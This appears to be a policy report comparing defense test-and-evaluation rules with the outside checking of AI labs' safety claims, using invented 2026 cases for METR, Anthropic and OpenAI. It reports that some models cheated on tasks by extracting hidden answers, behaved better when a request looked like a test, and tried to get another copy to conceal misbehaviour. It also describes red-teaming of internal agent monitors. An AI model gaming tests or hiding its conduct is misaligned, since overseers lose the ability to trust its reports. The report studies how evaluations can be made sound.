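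The incentives differ in one way, though. A radar company looks good when its radar performs well, so its engineers try hard to make it perform. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities looks good when its model fails at the test tasks. The developer can get that result without trying very hard, because the model may fail when testers prompt it clumsily, give it poor tools or stop early.

### What the department already asks for

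Paragraph 3.3.f of DoDI 5000.98 refers testers of AI-enabled systems to a companion manual numbered 5000.97, but the manual on that subject is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on the same day as the instruction. The wrong number is probably left over from drafting.

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers use a training dataset to build the model and a validation dataset to tune it. Developers and testers share a test dataset, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the other three and is never seen by the developers. This independent dataset has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar situations, allow for faulty inputs and grow over time.

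The independent set matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of new questions of a certain kind. If 30 of the 100 questions in a test were in its training data and it gets all 30 right, it will score about 72 percent. The developer may not know about the overlap, and nothing in the test record would reveal it.

Under paragraph 3.7.a(10) of DoDI 5000.98, the program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test organizations identify datasets for independent evaluation. The manual requires the service test agency to work with this agent to hold those datasets back. The Department of Defense doesn't define the agent's qualifications, and the program manager must also keep the program on schedule. An evaluator of commercial AI models would do better to appoint its own agent.

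Holding test questions back is also harder when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because every question the evaluator sends passes through them. The developer could store the questions and train the next version on them, perhaps unintentionally. An evaluator can avoid this by running a copy of the model on its own machines. Otherwise, it needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, and it should stop relying on questions it has already used.

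Under paragraph 3.7.b(7) of the instruction, the test working group advises the program manager on access to algorithms, data and model artifacts (the files that make up a trained model). The Department of Defense goes further in the manual, where testers are to help write contracts that give them the developer's training and validation data, the trained model, its training methods and access to the developer's computing environment. Testers need enough detail "to evaluate developer's model performance results", so the department expects them to check the developer's figures as well as produce their own.

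Testers may still get less than that. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs, because one organization develops the system and another tests it. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for DOT&E on evaluating systems when testers understand little or nothing of the algorithms. An evaluator without a contract has even less information.

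Testing also has to continue after the system enters service. Department of Defense Instruction (DoDI) 5000.98 calls for more dynamic follow-on tests of AI-enabled systems that will keep changing. Program managers and testers must agree on what triggers a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission.

As issued, however, the manual excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. Its separate guide for developmental testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), also leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Applying these rules to a chat assistant therefore extends them further than the department has.

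The department will soon have to go further. The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense act, gives it until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The framework must cover test procedures, documentation and the periods for validating models. It must also let the department use other federal agencies' assessments, but the section has no similar clause for developers' own results, so officials will have to decide whether to accept them.

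The department is also looking for tools that would make independent tests easier to run. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to different vendors' models and tests them (DefenseScoop, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the government would define the tests and wants them to be hard to game. With such a harness, an evaluator could rerun many of a developer's tests instead of debating whether to trust the reported results.

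### The conditions, translated

What a user gets from an AI model depends partly on what the developer adds to it. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It may also connect the model to tools such as web search and add safeguards such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. In the table, the configuration includes all of these.

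| Condition for a contractor's test | Requirement for an AI developer's result | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure suits the operational question | The developer states which uses and users the result covers | A score for refusing blunt requests passes for a score for safety |
| The record gives the configuration | The developer records the exact model version, system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards | Nobody can tell whether web search was on |
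| The equipment is production-representative | The developer tests what it will deploy | The developer tests the full model but gives customers a compressed copy |
| The contract provides access | The evaluator gets every transcript, the tasks, the grading method and use of the model | The evaluator sees only an average |
| The evaluator agrees to the plan | Both sides fix the tasks, number of attempts and scoring rules beforehand | The developer stops after a reassuring start |
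| An observer watches the test | The evaluator attends the runs or receives complete automatic logs | The developer runs the test five times and reports the best result |
| A panel authenticates the data | The evaluator checks the transcripts and the graders | A server error counts as a refusal |
| A panel scores by written criteria | Someone other than the developer applies a written definition of harm | The developer decides afterwards that partial instructions are harmless |
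| The evaluator fixes the discount weight early | The evaluator decides beforehand how much tests of earlier versions count | A large old test outweighs a small new one |
| Later changes trigger a review | The developer reports every update, and the evaluator repeats the affected tests | A new tool opens a route that nobody tested |

The safeguards should be on if the evaluator wants to know what customers can get from the assistant, and off if it wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. A developer could honestly report either result, and a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

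Testers can also learn from a configuration that nobody will deploy. If skilled testers try hard and get no useful help with a poison from a model whose safeguards are off, adding a filter is unlikely to make the model more dangerous, but adding web search might.

The number of attempts allowed can decide the result. A model that completes a task in 20 percent of its attempts has an 80 percent chance of failing if it gets one attempt, but an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer could test the model once and report that it failed, even though anyone willing to try ten times would probably succeed. The plan should base the number of attempts on how many a real user or attacker could realistically make.

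Graders need as much checking as transcripts. With thousands of answers to score, a developer may use a second AI model to label each one as harmful or harmless. Suppose this grader finds 2 harmful answers in 1,000 and misses 10 others. An evaluator who reads only the two flagged answers will agree with both labels and accept a rate of 0.2 percent, though the true rate is 1.2 percent. Reading 100 random unflagged answers gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and reading 300 gives a 97 percent chance. An AI grader is an automated test tool, and service test agencies already have to validate such tools before using their data.

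### Which results can pass on documents alone

Gilmore's 2010 rule on reusing another organization's penetration test is a useful guide. An evaluator might similarly accept an AI developer's result based on documents if the evaluator can recalculate it from complete logs, the tested version is the one in use, and a more skilled or determined tester would probably have gotten the same result.

The speed of the assistant's replies on specified computers meets these conditions. So does a record of whether a filter blocked each request on a fixed list, provided nobody applies the result to other requests. A score on a public set of mathematics problems meets them less clearly. The evaluator can use logs to confirm that the developer added up the score correctly, but not that the problems were absent from the model's training data. To check that the score doesn't depend on earlier exposure, the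 evaluator needs new problems, which are usually cheap to run.

An evaluator can also accept most unfavorable results on documents alone. If a developer reports that its model wrote a working computer virus, supplies the transcript and has an expert confirm that the virus works, the evaluator has little reason to wait for a second demonstration. The developer gains nothing by exaggerating, unless it wants to advertise the model's abilities.

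A claim that the model can't do something dangerous, or that its safeguards withstand attack, needs a new test because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and effort. Complete documents show every approach the developer's testers tried, but not whether a better one would have succeeded. For these tests, the evaluator should use its own staff, tasks it has withheld from the developer, and the deployed version of the model.

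Claims about people working with the model need fresh tests too. CNAS (2025), a think tank that studies defense policy, notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with operational performance. The harness the government requested would test whether people and AI together achieve better results than either would alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). A developer's score for the model by itself can't show this, just as the radar's detection range couldn't show how quickly a crew would give warning.

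Many AI tests are also quick and inexpensive to repeat, which favors running fresh ones. Repeating a drone flight takes a range, a crew and a day of good weather, while an evaluator may be able to repeat 1,000 written requests in an afternoon. Accepting a developer's automated test therefore saves little. Accepting a test saves much more when biologists must spend weeks judging whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. For that kind of test, the evaluator might check the documents closely, repeat a random sample of the tasks, and reserve its experts for attacks that the developer didn't try.

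### Two harmful answers in 1,000

Suppose a developer reports that an earlier version of its assistant gave 2 harmful completions in 1,000 attempts (0.2 percent). A harmful completion is an answer that gives real help with a request the assistant should have refused. The evaluator then makes 100 attempts on the deployed version, with new requests of the same kind, and gets 3 harmful completions (3 percent).

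Chance could explain some of the difference, so the evaluator can run the same check as for the radar's failures. If the two versions had equal rates, each of the five harmful completions had a one-in-eleven chance of falling in the evaluator's sample, because the evaluator made 100 of the 1,100 attempts. The probability that three or more would fall there is:

10 × (1/11)³ × (10/11)² + 5 × (1/11)⁴ × (10/11) + (1/11)⁵ ≈ 0.007

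That is too unlikely for the evaluator to accept the developer's figure for the deployed version. Pooling the samples would give 5 in 1,100, or about 0.5 percent, but that average would mostly describe a version customers no longer use. The evaluator's own attempts give a wide 95 percent interval, about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, but even the lower end is three times the developer's rate.

The next table shows what the evaluator could have concluded from other results. The last column gives a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate of harmful completions. If the true rate equaled that bound, a test would produce so few harmful completions only 5 percent of the time.

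| Harmful completions in the evaluator's 100 attempts | Chance of at least that many if the rates are equal | Upper 95% bound on the deployed version's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.6% |

If the evaluator had found no harmful completions, it would have had no reason to reject the developer's figure, but little reason to believe it. The upper bound would still be about 3 percent, fifteen times the reported rate. A deployed version with a true rate of 1 percent would produce no harmful completions in 100 attempts 37 percent of the time. The evaluator would need about 1,500 attempts with no harmful completions to show by its own test, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than 0.2 percent.

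The check also often misses smaller changes. If the update had raised the rate of harmful completions fivefold, from 0.2 to 1 percent, the evaluator would find two or more only about 26 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore set the number of attempts beforehand, based on the smallest increase it would care about.

The evaluator can't tell from three harmful completions in 100 why the rates differ. The update may have weakened the model's refusals, the evaluator may have written harder requests, or its graders may have been stricter. If the developer still has the earlier version, the evaluator can send it the same 100 requests and use the same graders. If the earlier version also produces three harmful completions, that would suggest that the requests or the grading explain the gap. If it produces none, that would be weak evidence that the update is responsible, because even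 if both versions had the same rate, all three harmful completions would come from the deployed version one time in eight. Either way, the developer's figure stays out of the evaluation until someone explains the gap.

The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote only ten requests and sent each one ten times, and all three harmful completions came from the same request. The evaluator has found one serious weakness but has much less evidence about the overall rate than 100 different requests would give. The log therefore has to show which attempts were repeats.

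A rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one harmful completion after about 350 attempts at a rate of 0.2 percent, or 23 attempts at 3 percent. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on whether the developer would notice and stop someone making that many attempts.

### No stable production version

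The Army can decide when its radars get new software, but a developer that runs an AI assistant on its own computers can change the model, the system prompt or the filter for every customer overnight, without changing the product's name. If an evaluation takes six weeks and the developer updates the assistant every month, the results will always describe an old version.

The comparison with production-representative equipment is weakest here. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers of AI can't easily generalize from particular tests. Small changes in the input can also change a model's output, so even a minor edit to the system prompt may matter.

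A large customer can ask for a copy that the developer won't change without notice. For everyone else, the developer could attach a version number to each answer, covering the system prompt and safeguards as well as the model. The evaluator could then accept a result for that version only and give it an expiry date. After each update, the evaluator could repeat a short automated test, and run a full test with expert attackers only when the update involves new training, new tools or weaker safeguards. As the 100 attempts showed, the short test will miss moderate changes, so the evaluator will trust some updates more than it should.

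### Uses that nobody listed

Planners can list most of the conditions that affect a radar, because they know what it is for. But people use a general-purpose assistant for tax forms, homework, software and medical questions, in many languages, and some will try to misuse it. The department's rule that test data must represent operations can be applied only if somebody has defined the operation.

An average over typical use can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model gives harmful completions to 0.1 percent of dangerous requests in English and to 5 percent of those in a language its developer rarely tested. If 2 percent of the test requests are in that language, the overall rate is about 0.2 percent, the same as the developer's figure in the example. But an attacker who discovers the weakness will use that language every time and succeed with 5 percent of requests, 25 times the overall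 rate.

An evaluator can respond by accepting narrower claims. A test can support the claim that "the deployed version refused 998 of 1,000 direct requests in English for help with poisons," but not the claim that "the model is safe." In Section 1533, Congress similarly told the department to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. This approach works well for an agency that controls how its staff use a model, but less well for a product that anyone can use for anything.

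### Models that may behave differently when tested

A radar detects a drone the same way whether or not an observer is in the cabin, but an AI model's answer depends on the words it receives. A test may contain wording that ordinary use doesn't, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy description of a crime. If training has made the model more cautious in response to such wording, it will do better in tests than in use.

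Suppose a model gives harmful completions to 3 percent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but to 0.2 percent when the request looks like a test. The developer could test the exact deployed version, fix the plan beforehand, invite observers, keep every transcript and use excellent graders, and still report a rate of about 0.2 percent. Ten times as many attempts would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 3 percent. An independent evaluator whose requests also looked like tests would get about the same result.

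Weapons testers face a milder form of this problem when a company tunes its radar to a drone route it has rehearsed, but they can change the route. The evaluator of an AI model can base its requests on real conversations and remove signs of a test, but can't be sure it has found them all. It can also compare test results with a sample of conversations after release. That requires access to private data, and dangerous requests may be too rare, or too different from those in the test, for the comparison to be conclusive.

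In its manual on AI, the Department of Defense requires testers to do more than test a system before release. They must also record unexpected outcomes in operation and support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An evaluator could require the same of a commercial developer before accepting its reported low rate of harmful completions. If the rate turned out to be wrong, the developer would have some chance of noticing and could withdraw the version quickly.

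## Compare current AI evaluation practice with those requirements

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the company's tests and conclusions. A few outside organizations run their own tests or review the company's reasoning. One of them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how much AI models can do on their own. METR has worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and it describes the terms of its access in its reports. Those reports show roughly how much an outsider could verify in late 2026.

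### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI model has to work out the rules by playing. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the games, published two scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent on one test harness (the software that runs the model through the tasks) and 99.9 percent on another.

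ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. These additions affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the other harness with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than it scored on the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

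Both scores are accurate. The higher one is relevant to a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, but anyone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the score from the standard harness. TNW admits that it and many others compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the improvement was about eightfold instead of thirteenfold.

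Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning. The complaint was reasonable, but OpenAI wanted a high score. A developer testing for dangerous abilities wants a low one, so it has no reason to object to a harness that discards its model's reasoning. If the harness can change a score by 37 points on a set of games, a low score on a weapons task means little until the evaluator knows which harness produced it.

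ARC Prize published the harness and the cost of each run, so readers could see why the scores differed. Developers also report some of their test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested how the model behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so those results describe the model rather than the product customers use.

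### Eleven hours, or 270

Scoring rules can change a result even more than the harness can. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

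METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

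The usual rule of counting detected cheating as failure suits a customer, who wants the work done properly. It suits a safety evaluator less well, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly, and the ability to break into a test is itself a concern. The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR caught, since METR counted any attempt it missed as a success.

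METR handled this result as a careful scoring panel should handle a disputed incident. It applied its existing rule, reported the alternatives, and told readers not to treat any of the three numbers as robust. It still had to reach a verdict, and it used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. So when the independent measurement failed, METR relied partly on the developer's own results. It disclosed this, which lets readers discount the verdict, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much those scores should count.

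### Mistakes in the tests

Even an agreed rule gives the wrong score if the test contains mistakes. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42 percent of them.

SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software faults to repair and checks the repairs automatically. OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and training on the problems raises it, so nobody can easily tell whether an old score was too high or too low.

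OpenAI looked for faults in the benchmark mainly among tasks that models had failed. Such an audit would miss tasks whose tests wrongly accept a bad repair, because those would look like successes. Correcting only the failed tasks would therefore raise every developer's score, including OpenAI's. OpenAI took the more cautious course and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

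Auditors could find these mistakes because they had the tasks. A developer's private tests may contain just as many mistakes, but an outsider who sees only a summary can't look for them. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own suites of AI research tasks and an internal survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other projects, but the public got only the summarized results.

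### What outsiders confirmed about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the summary of the model's system card, the company concludes that the model remains far from replacing Anthropic's own scientists and engineers in AI research. It adds that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. Anthropic also cites external testing in support of its conclusion, describing the results as "consistent with this determination."

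METR was one of the testers and described its work in METR (2026). It had access to the model for 10 business days, through the kind of connection software developers use, and gave it five tasks. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version.

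METR did not try to verify whether Opus 5.5 stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers intend. So the external tests support the claim that the model can't do a researcher's job, though five tasks are a small sample. They are much weaker support for the claim about the pace of development, because tasks given to a model can't replace Anthropic's internal records of how fast its staff work.

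Anthropic presents its main findings on weapons and cyberattacks as its own. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and it sees no sign that the model can develop new kinds of cyberattack. Both findings depend on how hard the testers tried, and readers of the summary have to trust Anthropic about that.

For alignment, Anthropic refers to its earlier *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. METR reviewed that argument too, but published its review four weeks after the model's release. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight."

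A customer could easily miss these differences. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it calls Opus 5.5 its strongest model yet on its main alignment test. Both statements can be true, but the alignment test is Anthropic's own, and METR did not check the result.

An outside evaluator could accept the unflattering parts of the card on the documents alone. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

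### What evaluators receive

Evaluators often get more access and information than ordinary customers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic also sent a draft of its internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions.

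Government evaluators receive unreleased models as well. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It reported on 28 September that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, by tampering with software those targets depended on, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

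Evaluators' right to publish has been weaker than their access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions and had an informal understanding that the staff were checking only for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight." Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review of its August risk report, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that they published the review without redactions and did not change their conclusions.

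A veto can influence an evaluator even if the company never uses it. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with several companies. It writes that its reliance on strong working relationships with them affected which redactions it chose to contest. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim. It also offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without public notice. If the company with the worst practices had left this way, readers would have seen only the better companies and could not have known that one was missing.

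METR's work on Sol also shows why tests of a finished model are not enough. Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation, and in one incident OpenAI reported, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior. But if a later model is caught misbehaving less often, it may have improved or learned to avoid the monitors, and METR considers it impossible to tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

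Outsiders have briefly had some of that deeper access, the closest AI equivalent so far to an observer in the radar cabin. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

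### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. The companies have carried out these pledges quite differently.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions.

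Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. So the evaluator looking at one of the gravest risks has the least freedom to report on it, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

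OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them in detail.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
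| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of its behavior |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and results; a longer study may follow in 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded in the company, working mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

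These projects could answer important questions, but thezvi argues they fall well short of Altman's promise because they are brief pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's project is narrower than the survey of misbehavior METR had proposed. OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase and meet its commitments under a White House accord.

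The publication terms are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule makes some sense because an employee may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that may exist only in an employee's memory. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which partly offsets this problem.

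Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, an engineer who is unsure of the rules will probably say less to an evaluator.

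It is too early to know whether evaluators learn more from inside. METR agreed to do its October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument before the new terms existed, so the review isn't evidence either way.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the replies

Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious people. Other details, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that both companies worried that evaluators would leak trade secrets and had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the same information may be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks.

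The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is an obvious target because it is a small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets.

Testing time is also limited. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales, and a rival may release first, so 10 business days of testing is understandable. But a skilled attacker will have months with the same model.

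METR accepts much of the case for secrecy. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for accidental leaks. In return, it has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. This is a good compromise, because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can judge how far to trust its conclusion.

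Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company compares its arrangement with evaluators to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators.

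A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, fits that standard poorly. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly.

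METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to the models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from funders. Not every evaluator can raise that much, and even METR depends on the companies for access. It has also evaluated models without any help from their developers, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such evaluations keep the evaluator fully independent, but they can start only after release and can't examine how the company trained or monitored the model.

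### What the rules require

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," but an evaluator working under it can't delay a release. By contrast, a major weapons program can't go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported.

The European Commission can insist on access that METR has to negotiate. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that don't comply. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate every new model, so the effect will depend on how often it uses these powers.

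Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits. A law like this guarantees that an outsider will review the developer, but the value of the audit will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see and publish.

### Conditions met, partly met and unmet

The ratings below cover the OpenAI and Anthropic cases described here, as of late November 2026. Other developers may do better or worse.

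| Condition | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The record gives the configuration | Met for ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize published the harness and cost behind each of Astra's scores. |
| The result states what it covers | Partly met | METR stated its limits for Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's announcement left them out. |
| The tested version is the deployed one | Partly met | METR had the final version of Sol. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without production safeguards. |
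| The evaluator has access to the model, tasks and logs | Partly met | Evaluators get models and some internal records, but seldom everything behind a developer's private tests. |
| Both sides agree on the plan beforehand | Partly met | Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on four claims to assess, for one pilot. |
| An observer watches | Partly met | METR has six people inside Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangements are short and narrow. |
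| Someone checks the data and the test | Partly met | Audits exposed errors in well-known benchmarks. Private tests get much less scrutiny. |
| Someone other than the developer scores the result | Partly met | METR judged Sol against one of OpenAI's thresholds. It did not do so for Opus 5.5. |
| The evaluator can publish freely | Partly met | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR, but SecureBio still needs approval. |
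| The weight of earlier or borrowed data is fixed beforehand | Unmet | METR used OpenAI's other scores to judge Sol without a set weight. |
| Later changes trigger a new review | Unmet | METR published a single evaluation of each model, based on tests before release. |
| The evaluator is independent of the developer | Unmet | Developers choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them. |
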